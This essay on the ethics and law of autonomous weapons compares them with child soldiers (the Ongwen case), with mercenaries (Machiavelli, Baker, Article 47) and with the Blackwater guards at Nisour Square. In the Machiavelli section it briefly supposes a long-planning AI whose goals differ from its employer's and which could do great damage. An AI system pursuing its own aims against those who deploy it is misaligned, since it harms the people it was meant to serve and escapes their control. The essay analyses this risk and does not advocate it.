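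In *Child Soldiers* (2006), the philosopher Jeff McMahan treats responsibility as a matter of degree. Parents, for example, blame a child a little for tormenting the cat but do not blame the dog. McMahan points out that many soldiers in regular armies are 18 or 19, and that a 17-year-old's capacity for moral judgement is not very different from theirs. He allows that some child soldiers may have no responsibility at all, and imagines a boy of eight whose captors force him to kill his best friend in front of the village, so that he can't go home. They indoctrinate him for several years, then drug him and send him to fight.

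The law professor Mark Drumbl more directly criticises the usual picture of child soldiers as purely victims. Reich (2013), reviewing Drumbl's book *Reimagining Child Soldiers in International Law and Policy*, explains that campaigners and international organisations hold this view, which Drumbl calls a legal fiction of "faultless passive victimhood". Drumbl proposes the idea of "circumscribed action" instead, meaning that a child soldier can act, refrain from acting or do something else, but only within narrow limits. Lawfare quotes his description of such children as "constrained but not choiceless". The limits vary, and older adolescents in particular often know what they are doing when they join an armed group.

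Ongwen's life fits this account fairly well. A friend from the early 1990s testified that the two of them had talked about the threats they lived under and had seen no way out. Ten years later, as a commander, Ongwen could have left but did not.

Former child soldiers often say they feel guilty. Thomason (2016), in *Guilt and Child Soldiers*, argues that this guilt makes sense and is morally appropriate. The guilt would clearly be mistaken if the children had been mere instruments. But a careful driver who kills a child through no fault of his own may feel something very similar, so the guilt is stronger evidence that former child soldiers see the killings as their own acts than that they deserve blame.

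Ongwen's case also bears on Sparrow's premise that a fighter's autonomy takes responsibility away from whoever sent him. Ongwen was as autonomous as any adult officer, and the ICC still wanted Kony for crimes the LRA committed in the same war. The judges found that Ongwen acted on a common plan with other LRA leaders in some of the attacks. A leader and a subordinate can both be fully guilty of the same massacre, because one person's guilt does not reduce the other's.

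### Whether an opponent owes child soldiers restraint

Under traditional just war theory, anyone who poses a threat in war is a legitimate target, so soldiers may fight a child exactly as they would fight an adult. McMahan rejects this because you don't lose your right to life when you threaten a murderer by fighting back. He argues that people are liable to attack when they are morally responsible for an unjust threat.

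He supports this with an imaginary case. A villain gives a man a drug that takes away all his self-control, then directs him to kill an innocent woman. She can save herself by killing either man. Nearly everyone thinks she should kill the villain, although the drugged man is attacking her. McMahan calls the drugged man a "nonresponsible threat" and argues that he is no more liable than a bystander. He admits that this conflicts with common sense, including his own intuition that she may kill the drugged man if she has no other way to survive.

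If the boy in McMahan's example is like the drugged man, opposing soldiers can justify killing him only as the lesser evil, for example to prevent his leaders from winning an unjust war. They would then have to accept more danger to themselves to harm as few of the children as possible. A commander might have to order tactics that would get more of his own soldiers killed. This assumes that the children are fighting for an unjust cause, since McMahan thinks nobody is justified in fighting them if their cause is just.

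Most child soldiers are probably partly responsible, and McMahan thinks they are then liable to attack to a lesser degree. Their lesser liability affects how much harm is proportionate. An objective that would justify killing an adult volunteer might not justify killing a conscripted boy, and soldiers might have to take risks to spare the boy that they would not have to take for the adult.

McMahan then raises a difficulty for this view. Suppose you take a drug that you expect to make you pleasantly high, but it makes you hallucinate and attack a stranger. Your mistake was slight and anyone might have made it. Still, if one of you has to die, it seems fairer that it be you, because the stranger did nothing wrong. By the same reasoning, soldiers need not sacrifice their own lives to spare children who are slightly responsible for attacking them. McMahan therefore thinks the reason to hold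 back in such cases is mercy, which may not be a strict duty. The children have hardly had a chance at life, and adults have already wronged them terribly.

*The Spectrum of Liability to Defensive Harm*, a later article on the same question, argues against him that justice requires restraint. If it does, soldiers who refuse to take the extra risk wrong the children, whereas if only mercy recommends restraint, those soldiers fall short of an ideal but do nobody an injustice.

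An attacker would not owe any of this to a present-day drone. Like the drugged man and the abducted boy, the drone is not responsible for the threat it poses, but their lack of responsibility protects them because they have lives to lose. McMahan mentions a falling rock and a charging tiger as things that can threaten a life without violating a right. Nobody owes a rock restraint, and our duties to a tiger exist because it can suffer.

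### Growing up and retraining

The comparison with AI is strongest in how a fighter's dispositions are formed. The LRA used fear, forced killing and promotion to make boys into fighters, then sent them to fight. Similarly, engineers adjust a program until it produces the results they want, and an army then deploys it. A commander who helped form a fighter's dispositions is partly responsible for them. If an army trains its own recognition software on carelessly chosen examples, it is more responsible for the resulting mistakes than it would be for the bad character of an adult recruit.

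International criminal law already covers people who commit crimes through others. The Appeals Chamber explained that a leader can do this through a child who is not criminally responsible, or through an organisation whose members are replaceable. The court convicted Ongwen of the attacks on Lukodi and Abok on this basis. A commander who used machines to massacre civilians would be in much the same legal position. The doctrine helps little when a machine attacks civilians and nobody intended it, because the leader must have the mental state the crime requires.

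Ongwen spent nine years with his family and at school before the LRA began to shape him. A seeker trained only to find tanks has no comparable background. A language model comes slightly closer, because it learns from an enormous range of human writing before anyone adapts it to military work. But its makers also choose that first stage, whereas Kony had no say in how Ongwen's parents raised him.

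Children also become responsible without anyone deciding that they should, and at similar enough rates for the law to pick an age. Software has no equivalent age, because its makers decide when it changes, and a new version may be better at recognising vehicles but worse at recognising surrender. Crootof (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, notes that it is unclear how existing law applies to weapons that keep learning in the field. Such a weapon is a little more like a child, because some of its dispositions come from experiences that nobody selected. But children come to understand why killing a prisoner is wrong as they grow up, while a weapon can become much more accurate without that understanding.

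The ICC judges held that only Ongwen's mental state at the time of the crimes mattered, and psychiatrists had to reconstruct it more than ten years later with hardly any records. Investigators could apply the same test, with better evidence, to an attack by a machine. If the army keeps an exact copy of the software and a recording of its sensor data, engineers can rerun the software on the same data. If the army updates the software without keeping the old version, it destroys the best evidence of why the attack happened.

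The other features of Ongwen's case do not carry over to present machines. The ban on recruiting children is meant to protect them from a loss that Ongwen evidently felt. At a peace meeting around 2004, he threatened to kill people and kept repeating that his education had been interrupted. A recognition program has no education to interrupt. Lawmakers could still borrow the idea of punishing whoever sends an unfit fighter to war, but they would do it to protect the people the machine might harm.

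Retraining a machine and rehabilitating a former soldier both aim to replace dangerous dispositions with better ones. Many former LRA captives received amnesty and went home, where they had to live among neighbours who remembered the war. Rehabilitation is for the sake of the former soldier as well as the neighbours, and it takes time and needs his participation. When the judges sentenced Ongwen, they remarked that he had spoken at length about his own suffering and had shown no empathy for his victims. Engineers can retrain a machine without any change of heart, and they do it for the people who will use or encounter it.

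Overwriting a person's values to make him a more useful fighter is close to what the LRA did to the boys it abducted. Retraining a tank seeker wrongs nobody, and leaving a known fault in it would be reckless. Retraining would need a justification only if engineers built a system that could itself be wronged. The ease of retraining such a system would be a reason to give it more protection, because a child can at least resist, remember home or run away.

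## What Machiavelli held against mercenaries, and whether it applies to machines

Rulers short of soldiers have often hired them, and people have long suspected that hired fighters will desert or betray whoever pays them. The Florentine official Niccolò Machiavelli made the best-known version of this complaint in chapter 12 of *The Prince*, written in about 1513. Deane-Peter Baker, the ethicist who compares autonomous weapons with dogs and mercenaries, thinks that the main objections to these weapons repeat the old objections to mercenaries and are no stronger.

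### Italy's hired captains

In the fifteenth century, Italian states fought their wars largely through *condottieri*, captains who supplied their own companies of soldiers under contract. Machiavelli called mercenaries "useless and dangerous". He thought they were useless because a small wage was not enough to make them willing to die for their employer, so they served happily in peacetime and ran when the enemy came. He thought they were dangerous because an incompetent captain would lose the war and a capable one would use his army for his own advancement.

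One of Machiavelli's examples was Francesco Sforza, whom Milan hired to fight Venice after the Milanese duke died in 1447. Sforza defeated the Venetians, then joined them against Milan and made himself its duke. Venice hired the Count of Carmagnola, who won battles for the city and then seemed to lose interest in the war. The Venetians did not trust him enough to keep him and were afraid to let him go, so they executed him. The Englishman John Hawkwood served Florence without seizing it, but Machiavelli wrote that Hawkwood's loyalty was unproven because he had made no conquests that would have tested it, which makes Machiavelli's argument against mercenaries hard to refute.

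Machiavelli also complained that the captains had made war too comfortable by avoiding night attacks and winter campaigns and releasing prisoners without ransom. He exaggerated. He wrote elsewhere that only one man died at the battle of Anghiari in 1440, after falling from his horse, but other accounts put the dead in the hundreds. The militia he had organised for Florence fled from Spanish troops at Prato in 1512, so fighting for one's own state doesn't guarantee courage either.

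The philosopher Tony Coady, in *Mercenary Morality* (1992), found three charges in Machiavelli's chapter on mercenaries. Mercenaries will not fight hard enough, they may seize power, and they either have the wrong motive for fighting or lack the right one. The first two are claims about how mercenaries tend to behave, so evidence can count for or against them, and a careful employer can reduce the risk. Machiavelli partly conceded this. He said anyone with an army might turn on his ruler, and he advised a prince to command in person and a republic to send one of its citizens, recalling him if he is bad at the job and restraining him by law if he is good at it.

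### Cowardice and ambition in machines

Machiavelli complained that mercenaries were unwilling to die for their employers. That complaint does not apply to machines, which need no courage and can be sent on missions that no soldier would survive. But some of what he resented in mercenary captains saved lives. Men who hoped to survive the war, and who might work for the other side the next year, had reason to spare a beaten enemy. A machine has no such reason, so if an army wants it to spare people, engineers have to design it to do so.

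Machiavelli's dilemma about captains fits a system that makes long plans of its own much better than it fits a missile seeker, which has no ambition. A weak planner is of little use, while a strong one could do great damage if its goals differed from its employer's. A more familiar danger comes from the person in command. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament building, and the men who would have had to do it refused. Obedient machines would not have refused. Soldiers' loyalty to something beyond their orders protects a country from its own generals as well as from its enemies, and a machine has no such loyalty unless its makers have somehow given it one.

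### Whether fighting for money is wrong

Sarah Percy's history *Mercenaries* (2007) argues that people in very different periods disliked mercenaries because they fought outside the control of a legitimate authority and for their own gain instead of a shared cause.

Tony Lynch and Adrian Walsh examined the complaint that mercenaries fight for gain in *The Good Mercenary?* (2000). A mercenary need not be someone who would do anything for money, and such a person would be frightening in any trade. He can want to be paid and still refuse to fight in an unjust war or to shoot prisoners. Many regular soldiers also enlist for the wages. Some who fight purely for their nation have done terrible things to people from other nations, so money is not obviously the worst motive for fighting.

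Cécile Fabre goes further in *In Defence of Mercenarism* (2010), which argues that people have a right to sell their services as soldiers. Fabre bases this right on the freedom to choose one's occupation and a threatened community's interest in being able to hire defenders. If a foreigner may join a country's just defence without pay, it is hard to see how a salary makes the same fighting wrong. The right does not extend to helping an unjust war, which unpaid volunteers may not do either.

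James Pattison is more critical of private force. In *The Morality of Private War* (2014), he considers objections concerning the individual contractor, the state that hires him and the effect on international order. Many of them depend on poor regulation, which governments could improve. Pattison thinks that others would remain even under better regulation, and concludes that states should prefer public armies, although using private ones may occasionally be permissible.

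Fabre seems to me right about the individual fighter, and Pattison's stronger points concern institutions.

A motive can make someone a worse person without making what he does impermissible. For example, a surgeon who operates only for the fee still acts permissibly if the patient needs the operation and the surgeon does it properly.

### Article 47

The law of war mostly ignores why people fight, except in its definition of a mercenary. In 1976 a court in Luanda tried thirteen captured British and American mercenaries who had fought in Angola's civil war, and Angola executed four. One of the four, Costas Georgiou, had ordered a group of his own men shot. Another, the American Daniel Gearhart, had been in the country for only a few days. A year later, states adopted Article 47 of Additional Protocol I, which denies a mercenary the right to be a combatant or a prisoner of war. His captors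 can therefore prosecute him for killings that would be lawful for a soldier.

ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, lists six conditions, and a person must meet them all:

1. Someone recruited him specially to fight in the conflict.
2. He takes a direct part in the fighting.
3. He does so essentially for private gain, and a warring party has promised him far more than it pays its own soldiers of similar rank and function.
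4. He is neither a national of a warring party nor a resident of territory it controls.
5. He does not belong to a warring party's armed forces.
6. No state outside the conflict sent him on official duty as a member of its armed forces.

The condition about gain requires both a motive and a rate of pay, and a court can see only the rate of pay. Almost nobody meets all six conditions. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, quotes the historian Geoffrey Best's remark that anyone who fails to escape the definition "deserves to be shot – and his lawyer with him!" Global Challenges' *The Privatisation of War* (2019) notes that the nationality condition alone excluded the American, British, Canadian and Australian contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan, because their countries were parties to those wars.

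Article 47 applies only to persons, and its penalty, the loss of prisoner-of-war status, would have no effect on a machine, which has no such status. The soldiers who launch the machine keep theirs. Existing law therefore gives little support to the view that a fighter needs a proper motive.

### Baker on trust, motive and dignity

Baker defended armed contractors in *Just Warriors, Inc.* (2011) before turning to autonomous weapons. He later sat on an international panel that advised the diplomats negotiating over these weapons. In *The Robot Dogs of War*, Baker (2021) argues that some of the most common objections to them are "overstated, misguided, or otherwise dependent on outside circumstance". In *Should We Ban Killer Robots?*, he considers objections based on trust, control, motive and dignity, and concludes that even together they do not justify a ban.

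Trust depends on circumstances. A government that doubts a security company can check its record, give it a narrow task and have an officer supervise it, and an army can do much the same with a machine. A machine may even be easier to trust, because it cannot hide a wish to change sides. But, as Roff and Danks pointed out, a machine lacks the motives that help people predict one another. An employer who knows that a mercenary wants money can at least guess that he will leave when the pay stops.

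The comparison with mercenaries holds for one objection about motive, that the fighter does not love the country he fights for. If a guard who fights for wages and keeps the law does his enemies no wrong, then killing can be permissible without patriotism, and a machine's lack of it is no objection. But even the greediest mercenary has other motives. He may be ashamed to shoot a child, or may simply not want to. The comparison therefore doesn't answer the objection that a machine has no good motives at all.

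Baker makes a separate argument about dignity in *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018). The objection's proponents say that death by an autonomous weapon violates human dignity even if the weapon picks its targets perfectly. Baker replies that dignity, in the sense of a worth every human has without earning it, is a surprisingly recent idea. The American Declaration of Independence does not use the term, and neither did most campaigners against slavery. He has not seen a convincing explanation of how an autonomous weapon violates dignity when other weapons do not. He also notes that China's written submissions to the UN expert group included essentially all the usual objections except this one.

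Baker's main point is that the violation of dignity would often be invisible. He expects armies to prefer weapons that can switch between a remote pilot and autonomous operation. When such an aircraft kills someone, observers could say only that the victim's dignity might have been violated, because only the person at the switch would know. Baker grants that a peeping Tom violates his victim's privacy even if nobody catches him, but he finds invisible violations an odd basis for rules about war. He thinks such rules almost always aim to reduce physical harm and work best when armies can follow them without losing.

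The law of war already depends on facts that outsiders cannot see, so invisibility is a weaker objection than it looks. A pilot who bombs a school by mistake leaves the same ruins as one who does it deliberately. Investigators need records to tell the two apart, and a weapon that switches modes could keep records too. The existing rules also cover more than physical harm. The Geneva Conventions forbid humiliating prisoners, and soldiers commit a crime if they mutilate a corpse, even though it can no longer suffer.

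Baker's complaint about the missing explanation is harder to answer. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* similarly argues that supporters of a ban have not agreed on a feature that belongs to all autonomous weapons, belongs to no other weapon, and always violates dignity. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* offers the start of an answer. The military analyst Paul Scharre had observed that soldiers have never owed their enemies a dignified death. The article replies that the manner of death is irrelevant, because respect is what moral agents owe one another. If so, the comparison with mercenaries cannot settle the matter, because mercenaries, unlike machines, are moral agents.

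### No motive or a bad one

Soldiers' motives are often poor. The roboticist Ronald Arkin relied on a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq when he argued that machines could fight more ethically than people. Fewer than half of the soldiers and marines surveyed agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* cites the same survey to argue that a robot need only behave better than the average soldier, not perfectly. A machine is not frightened at a checkpoint or angry about a dead friend. It can wait for a car to come closer when a nervous private might fire.

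Sparrow objects that this sets the wrong standard. If one unit carelessly kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters, it is no defence that other units kill three. We can reasonably demand that a person never kill a civilian deliberately or carelessly, even though people often fail. According to Sparrow, comparing averages makes sense only if the number of dead is all that matters. *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) accepts that its argument is about results, and adds that a state that wants to use the weapon must always prove that the weapon does better than people would.

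Sparrow's example works because the soldiers in it are at fault. It applies less well to a commander choosing between two careful ways of attacking the same position, one of which will probably kill fewer civilians. That commander has good reason to choose the safer way, whether it involves troops or machines, unless something else is wrong with it.

Because machines have no motives, they also lack some of the restraint that soldiers have. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell was waiting to shoot at Fascist soldiers when a man jumped out of the enemy trench and ran along it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell did not fire, partly because a man holding up his trousers looked to him like a fellow creature rather than a Fascist. He admitted that he was also a poor shot and was thinking about getting back to his own trench. The laws of war would have allowed him to fire,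 and an autonomous weapon programmed to attack enemy soldiers would have done so.

An army could write a rule that spares half-dressed men, and the man Orwell spared would have been just as glad of it, but no one would have thought of that rule beforehand. Sympathy and hatred both influence soldiers in situations that no rule covers. Whether a force with neither would kill fewer people needlessly depends on how common each is among the soldiers it replaces, and nobody has good figures for how often soldiers hold their fire.

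Motives also matter in organised killing. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, reject the idea that unemotional violence is more humane. They argue that systematic killing makes it easier to treat its targets as worthless and weakens the moral judgement of the people who carry it out. They begin with Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who suffered intense guilt over his minor part in the bombing of Hiroshima, a mission that did not require anyone to hate the city's people.

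Renic and Schwarz give good reason to doubt that removing anger removes the danger. The worst massacres have had planners, who were often calm, and a machine with no motive would serve a calm planner well. The history they describe does not show that machines would have made those massacres worse, because people were capable of carrying them out, though human participants occasionally refused and machines would not.

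### Respect for the person killed

Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* asks whether a machine still wrongs people if it attacks only those whom a soldier could lawfully attack. It builds on *War and Massacre* (1972), an essay by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel held that when we intentionally do something to people, even in war, we must direct it at them as persons, in a way they could recognise as a response to them. Shooting at a soldier because he is fighting meets this demand, but bombing his family to make him give up does not.

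Sparrow argues that telling combatants from civilians both saves lives and acknowledges the people on the other side. When a robot picks the target, nobody seems to decide whether that person should live or die, and Sparrow finds this profoundly disrespectful.

He then raises a difficulty for his own argument, which assumes that the robot does the killing. If the robot is only a tool, the relationship that matters is between the officer who launched it and the person it kills. The officer does not know who that person is, but neither does someone who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. Someone who lays a mine cannot know, because it is not yet determined who will step on it. If respect is possible in those cases, it should also be possible when an officer launches a robot.

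Sparrow falls back on convention. He argues that societies partly decide what counts as respectful, as they do with the treatment of corpses, and that shared conventions have moral force. He cites a survey that found strong hostility to robots with permission to kill, and takes this as a sign that many people believe such killing disrespects the value of a human life. Defenders of autonomous weapons say that a Hellfire missile kills in the same way whether it comes from a crewed helicopter or an autonomous drone. Sparrow answers that if the drone is the officer's means of killing, the whole drone is the weapon, and using it can be disrespectful even if the explosion is identical.

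Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves deny any such difference in *Robots and Respect*. They also argue that sending machines fits an ordinary understanding of respect if sending soldiers would be permissible and the machines would probably kill fewer civilians. Sparrow answered in *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016) that some means of waging war are wrong in themselves. Poison gas is a usual example, but gas and napalm cause terrible and needless suffering, which an autonomous weapon firing ordinary ammunition need not cause.

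An argument from convention also depends on people continuing to feel as they do, so Sparrow's objection could fade without being refuted if the public got used to the weapon. He considers the suggestion that civilians near the fighting might prefer machines to frightened or racist teenage soldiers, but rejects it because the attacker has forced the choice on them. He is right that this is not real consent, but if an attacker knew which danger the civilians preferred, choosing the other would be a strange way to respect them.

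### Who may kill a soldier

Jenkins and Purves thought that autonomous weapons could harm their targets' rights. They had argued elsewhere that it is wrong to let a machine choose whom to kill because it cannot act for moral reasons. In a later paper with Michael Skerker, they admit a weakness in that argument. A machine that cannot act for good reasons cannot act for bad ones either, so the argument implies that we should welcome the machines if most soldiers killed from evil motives.

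*Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (Skerker, Purves and Jenkins) bases an objection to autonomous weapons on an unwritten contract between soldiers. People normally have a right not to be killed. On this account, soldiers give up that right only towards enemy soldiers who follow the rules, and in return may target those soldiers. If they gave it up completely, anybody could shoot them. Soldiers can make this arrangement only with someone capable of having duties, which requires understanding that other people's lives matter to them as one's own does. A machine cannot understand this, so soldiers have never given it permission to target them.

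The officer cannot pass on his permission. Skerker and colleagues compare him to an accountant, who may read a client's papers but may not send them to another firm, and to an executive, who cannot hand a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. An officer who deploys an autonomous weapon therefore breaks the contract and wrongs the soldiers it attacks, however accurate the weapon is. So would an officer who deployed an army of trained dogs, children or sociopaths.

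On this view, it matters to the person killed whether the killer is able to act for moral reasons, but not whether he actually does. A mercenary who thinks only of his pay still has that ability, so Baker's comparison fails on this point.

The account has some odd results. Two enemy riflemen might behave identically and obey every rule, though one is a psychopath who cannot care about anyone else's life. On this view, the psychopath violates his victim's rights and the other rifleman does not, even though neither victim could ever notice the difference. It is also unclear why soldiers would agree to such terms. Skerker and colleagues base the contract partly on its benefits to soldiers on both sides, and if a machine recognised surrender more reliably than people do, those soldiers might benefit from a contract that allowed the machine.

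Skerker and colleagues accept that a simple weapon is only the means by which a person kills. Their objection applies to a sophisticated machine that selects targets for itself but does not understand what it is doing. On this view, a missile is acceptable if its crew chose the tank it homes in on. A drone that searches a valley for any tank is harder to classify, because it selects the target but understands no more than the missile does.

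A freelance mercenary may also lack permission to kill on this account, but for a different reason. Soldiers give up their right not to be killed by members of other states' armed forces, and he belongs to none. A state can remedy that by enlisting him, as France does with foreigners in its Foreign Legion. Enlisting a machine would not give it permission, because it does not understand what a life is worth to the person living it.

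## The Nisour Square killings and the accountability of contractors

The State Department hired guards from Blackwater, a private security company, to protect its diplomats in Iraq. In September 2007 some of these guards, who were not enlisted in the US military, shot dozens of civilians in Baghdad. American courts spent the next twelve years deciding whether they could punish the shooters, and how severely.

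### 16 September 2007

Around noon a car bomb went off near an American official under Blackwater's protection. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Blackwater Employee Sentenced to Life Imprisonment for Murder in 2007 Shooting*, a support team of 19 guards in four armed trucks drove to a checkpoint at the edge of the Green Zone, the fortified government district. Their shift leader then disregarded an order from Blackwater's command and took them on to block Nisour Square, a busy traffic circle next to the zone.

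The D.C. Circuit's 2017 appeal ruling in *United States v. Slatten* describes what followed. The guards and Iraqi police stopped the traffic, and two or three minutes later witnesses heard shots and a woman screaming for her son. A bullet had hit the driver of a white Kia, Ahmed Haithem Ahmed Al Rubia'y, in the forehead. He was an aspiring doctor taking his mother to an appointment. Days earlier, a Blackwater analyst had warned that insurgents might use that type of car as a bomb.

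One Iraqi policeman waved at the convoy to stop shooting while another tried to open the Kia's driver's door. Then the vehicle in front moved off and the Kia rolled forward. The guards fired heavily into it, killed the passenger and set the car alight with grenades. They then shot at people south of the square who were fleeing or looking for cover. One guard radioed that the convoy was under fire, but others could not find any attacker.

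Seven of the 19 guards fired their weapons. By the Justice Department's count, they killed 14 people, including boys of 9 and 11, and injured at least 17. Iraqi officials counted 17 dead.

### The prosecutions

State Department officials interviewed the guards straight after the shooting and required them to answer. Under American law, prosecutors may not use, even indirectly, a statement the government has compelled against the person who made it. In 2009 a judge dismissed the whole case after finding that grand jury witnesses had relied on the guards' statements. An appeals court revived it in 2011 and told the judge to look at each defendant separately. The government then started again with new prosecutors and a new grand jury.

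By then the time limit for charging one guard, Nicholas Slatten, with manslaughter had run out, so prosecutors charged him with first-degree murder, which has no time limit. Another guard, Jeremy Ridgeway, had pleaded guilty and testified against the others. In October 2014, after seven weeks of deliberation, a jury convicted all four defendants.

| Guard | Convictions | Sentence in 2015 | Sentence in 2019 |
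|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholas Slatten | First-degree murder | Life | Life, after a new trial |
| Paul Slough | 13 counts of manslaughter, 17 of attempted manslaughter | 30 years and a day | 15 years |
| Evan Liberty | 8 of manslaughter, 12 of attempted manslaughter | 30 years and a day | 14 years |
| Dustin Heard | 6 of manslaughter, 11 of attempted manslaughter | 30 years and a day | 12 years and 7 months |

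The sentences changed because of the 2017 appeals court ruling. Soon after the shooting, one of the other defendants had said that he, not Slatten, fired first. The court held that Slatten should have been tried separately so that a jury could hear this. His second trial ended without a verdict, and a jury convicted him again at the third. The other three had received their 30 years under a law that sets a fixed minimum sentence for using firearms in violent crimes. Two of the three appeal judges thought that applying this minimum to guards whose job required them to carry machine guns was cruel and unusual punishment.

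Judge Royce Lamberth said at the resentencing, "We hold our Armed Forces and our contractors accountable for their actions," according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Blackwater Employee RE-Sentenced for Fatal 2007 Shooting at Nisur Square* (2019). On 22 December 2020 President Trump pardoned all four former Blackwater guards, who had spent about six years in prison. The UN working group on mercenaries condemned the pardons as a breach of international law. It had welcomed the original sentences and called the case a "landmark trial", according to Moyo's *Former Blackwater Security Guards Sentenced for Iraq Killings* (2015).

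### Why the courts struggled

Iraq could not try the guards because in 2004 the American-led occupation authority had exempted foreign contractors from Iraqi law for anything they did under their contracts, and the exemption was still in force. Iraq revoked Blackwater's licence, but the company stayed on for some time under the State Department, as *US Court Sentences Blackwater Guards Over 2007 Baghdad Massacre* notes.

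American jurisdiction was also doubtful. Military courts used to try civilians who accompanied the army abroad, but the Supreme Court ended this with rulings in 1957 and 1960 because such courts denied civilians their constitutional rights. No American court could then try many of the crimes these civilians committed abroad. In 2000 Congress gave ordinary federal courts power over the Defense Department's contractors. After the abuses at Abu Ghraib, where some of the contractors worked under an Interior Department contract, Congress extended the law to other agencies' contractors, but only if their employment "relates to supporting the mission of the Department of Defense overseas".

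Slatten and the others worked for the State Department and argued that the law did not cover them. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, because by 2007 the military's mission in Iraq included rebuilding the country, which was also the diplomats' work, and because Blackwater's guards freed soldiers from escort duty. In their petition to the Supreme Court, *Slough v. United States* (2018), the guards called this reading "virtually boundless". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the ruling stood. The ruling would be less help in prosecuting a contractor who guarded diplomats in a country where the American military had only a small role.

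The guards also worked for Blackwater rather than directly for the government. A soldier who takes his unit somewhere against orders commits an offence under military law, but when the shift leader of the Blackwater team, call sign Raven 23, did so, he was disobeying his employer.

Soldiers would not necessarily have faced justice sooner. In *Mercenaries and War*, McFate (2019) compares Nisour Square with Haditha, where US Marines killed 24 unarmed Iraqis in 2005 after a bomb killed one of their comrades. The Marines had a chain of command and were subject to courts-martial, but prosecutors dropped most of the charges. The squad leader, Frank Wuterich, pleaded guilty to negligent dereliction of duty and served no time. (McFate writes incorrectly that a court-martial acquitted him.) Until the pardons, the contractors had been punished far more heavily than the Marines. Military law makes it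 possible to prosecute soldiers, but a military that does not want to convict its own people can still avoid doing so.

### Dickinson on contractors and drones

Laura Dickinson, a law professor who had earlier studied the outsourcing of war, argues in *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors* that hiring contractors and automating weapons both move force outside the rules made for soldiers, and that together they do more damage than either alone. At the peak of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the United States employed more than 260,000 contractors there, at times more than its troops.

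The two trends also depend on each other. Keeping armed Predator or Reaper drones on patrol for 24 hours can take 350 people, many of them contractors, who service the aircraft, load bombs and study the video. The Air Force says contractors do not choose targets, but a contractor watching live footage reportedly came close to directing a Navy commando to one.

Dickinson first looks at who decides to go to war. When President Obama joined the bombing of Libya in 2011 without asking Congress, government lawyers justified this partly by the low risk to American troops. Drones and contractors both keep that risk low on paper, because official casualty figures include neither. But when a crowd in Fallujah hung the bodies of Blackwater guards from a bridge in 2004, the outrage in America helped to bring on a Marine assault on the city. Losing drones would not have done that, so the worry about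 presidents going to war without Congress applies more strongly to machines.

In criminal trials, command responsibility applies only to a superior who had effective control over the subordinate, and a government official who supervises a large contract probably lacks that control over an individual guard. The doctrine also assumes that the subordinate committed a crime, which requires a guilty mind. Unlike a contractor, an autonomous weapon cannot have a guilty mind, so there may be no crime for the commander to answer for.

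The lawyer Jens David Ohlin has replied that control is what matters, and that a commander can be guilty whether or not the instrument has a mind. Dickinson answers that people often lack real control over complex systems, and that even Ohlin requires the commander to be at least reckless.

Dickinson traces the difficulty to Nuremberg. Prosecutors there asked the tribunal to declare six Nazi organisations criminal, so that later courts could convict people for belonging to them. The judges accepted only three, and insisted that courts spare members who had been drafted or had not known of the crimes, unless they had taken part themselves. The philosopher David Luban points out that many Nazi officials had avoided finding out what they were part of, which is a kind of guilt. Dickinson worries that the engineers, analysts and mechanics behind an automated weapon may really not know what they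 are part of.

This describes a drone's supporting staff better than it describes Raven 23. The guards at Nisour Square fired their own guns at people they could see, and the main factual dispute was over who fired first. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) also denies that technology creates the gap. It blames institutions for choosing, deliberately or negligently, to let a machine's output stand between a leader and the killing, which it calls a "moral car wash". Institutions were to blame for much of what went wrong after Nisour Square, since officials wrote the exemption from Iraqi law and Congress wrote the narrow statute. The argument is less convincing for accidents that happen even when everyone has been careful.

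### Baker on control and accountability

Baker observes that national armies are at least as tempted as mercenaries to seize power. In his book on contractors, *Just Warriors, Inc.*, he drew on the political scientist Peter Feaver's agency theory. In this theory, a government that gives a job to armed people, whether or not they are soldiers, cannot see everything they do, so some may shirk or pursue their own aims. The government keeps control by choosing them carefully, watching them and punishing those who misbehave.

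Before Nisour Square, the State Department monitored Blackwater too little. Afterwards it put its own agents in the company's convoys and cameras in the vehicles, which suggests that it could have controlled the contractors earlier if it had made more effort. An army could monitor a machine even more closely than the department monitored Blackwater after the killings.

Fear of prison may keep a guard from firing, but a machine cannot fear prison. The comparison with contractors is therefore a good answer to people who say that nobody could control an autonomous weapon, but a weaker one to people who ask who will be held accountable for what it does.

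### Guilty people and none

Suppose Raven 23's lead truck had carried an automatic gun set to fire at any car of a flagged type that approached the halted convoy. If Al Rubia'y had let his car creep forward in the queue, the gun would have killed him and his mother. That setting would be reckless in a city full of ordinary white cars, and whoever approved it could be guilty of a crime. A better gun would also take into account the car's speed, distance and the driver's response to warnings. It would kill fewer innocent people, but its remaining mistakes would be harder to blame on anyone, so better engineering could create the responsibility gap that Sparrow describes.

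The gun would probably not have gone on to shoot at people running away to the south. Prosecutors said Slatten fired the first shot out of hatred for Iraqis, a more sinister motive than the greed Machiavelli's critics usually discuss, and one a machine would not have had.

Investigators would also have an easier job in one respect, because a gun's recordings are not testimony. The 2009 case was dismissed under a rule that protects people from having their own compelled statements used against them, and that rule would not cover the recordings. It would still protect the engineers and operators, so an army should secure the recordings first and let prosecutors advise on the interviews.

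The trial also let victims face the men responsible for the killings. Mohammed Kinani, whose son died in the square, testified against the guards and spoke at their sentencing in 2015. The verdict had not healed him, and he told The Intercept (2015) that he still woke his neighbours by shouting in his sleep. If a well-made machine had killed his son by accident, he could have questioned an engineer or an officer, but neither would have been the killer.

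### Which reforms could carry over

In 2008, 17 states agreed on the Montreux Document, which sets out states' existing legal duties regarding security companies and recommends licensing, background checks and clear contracts. The document is not binding. Companies later signed a code of conduct, and an association now monitors its member companies.

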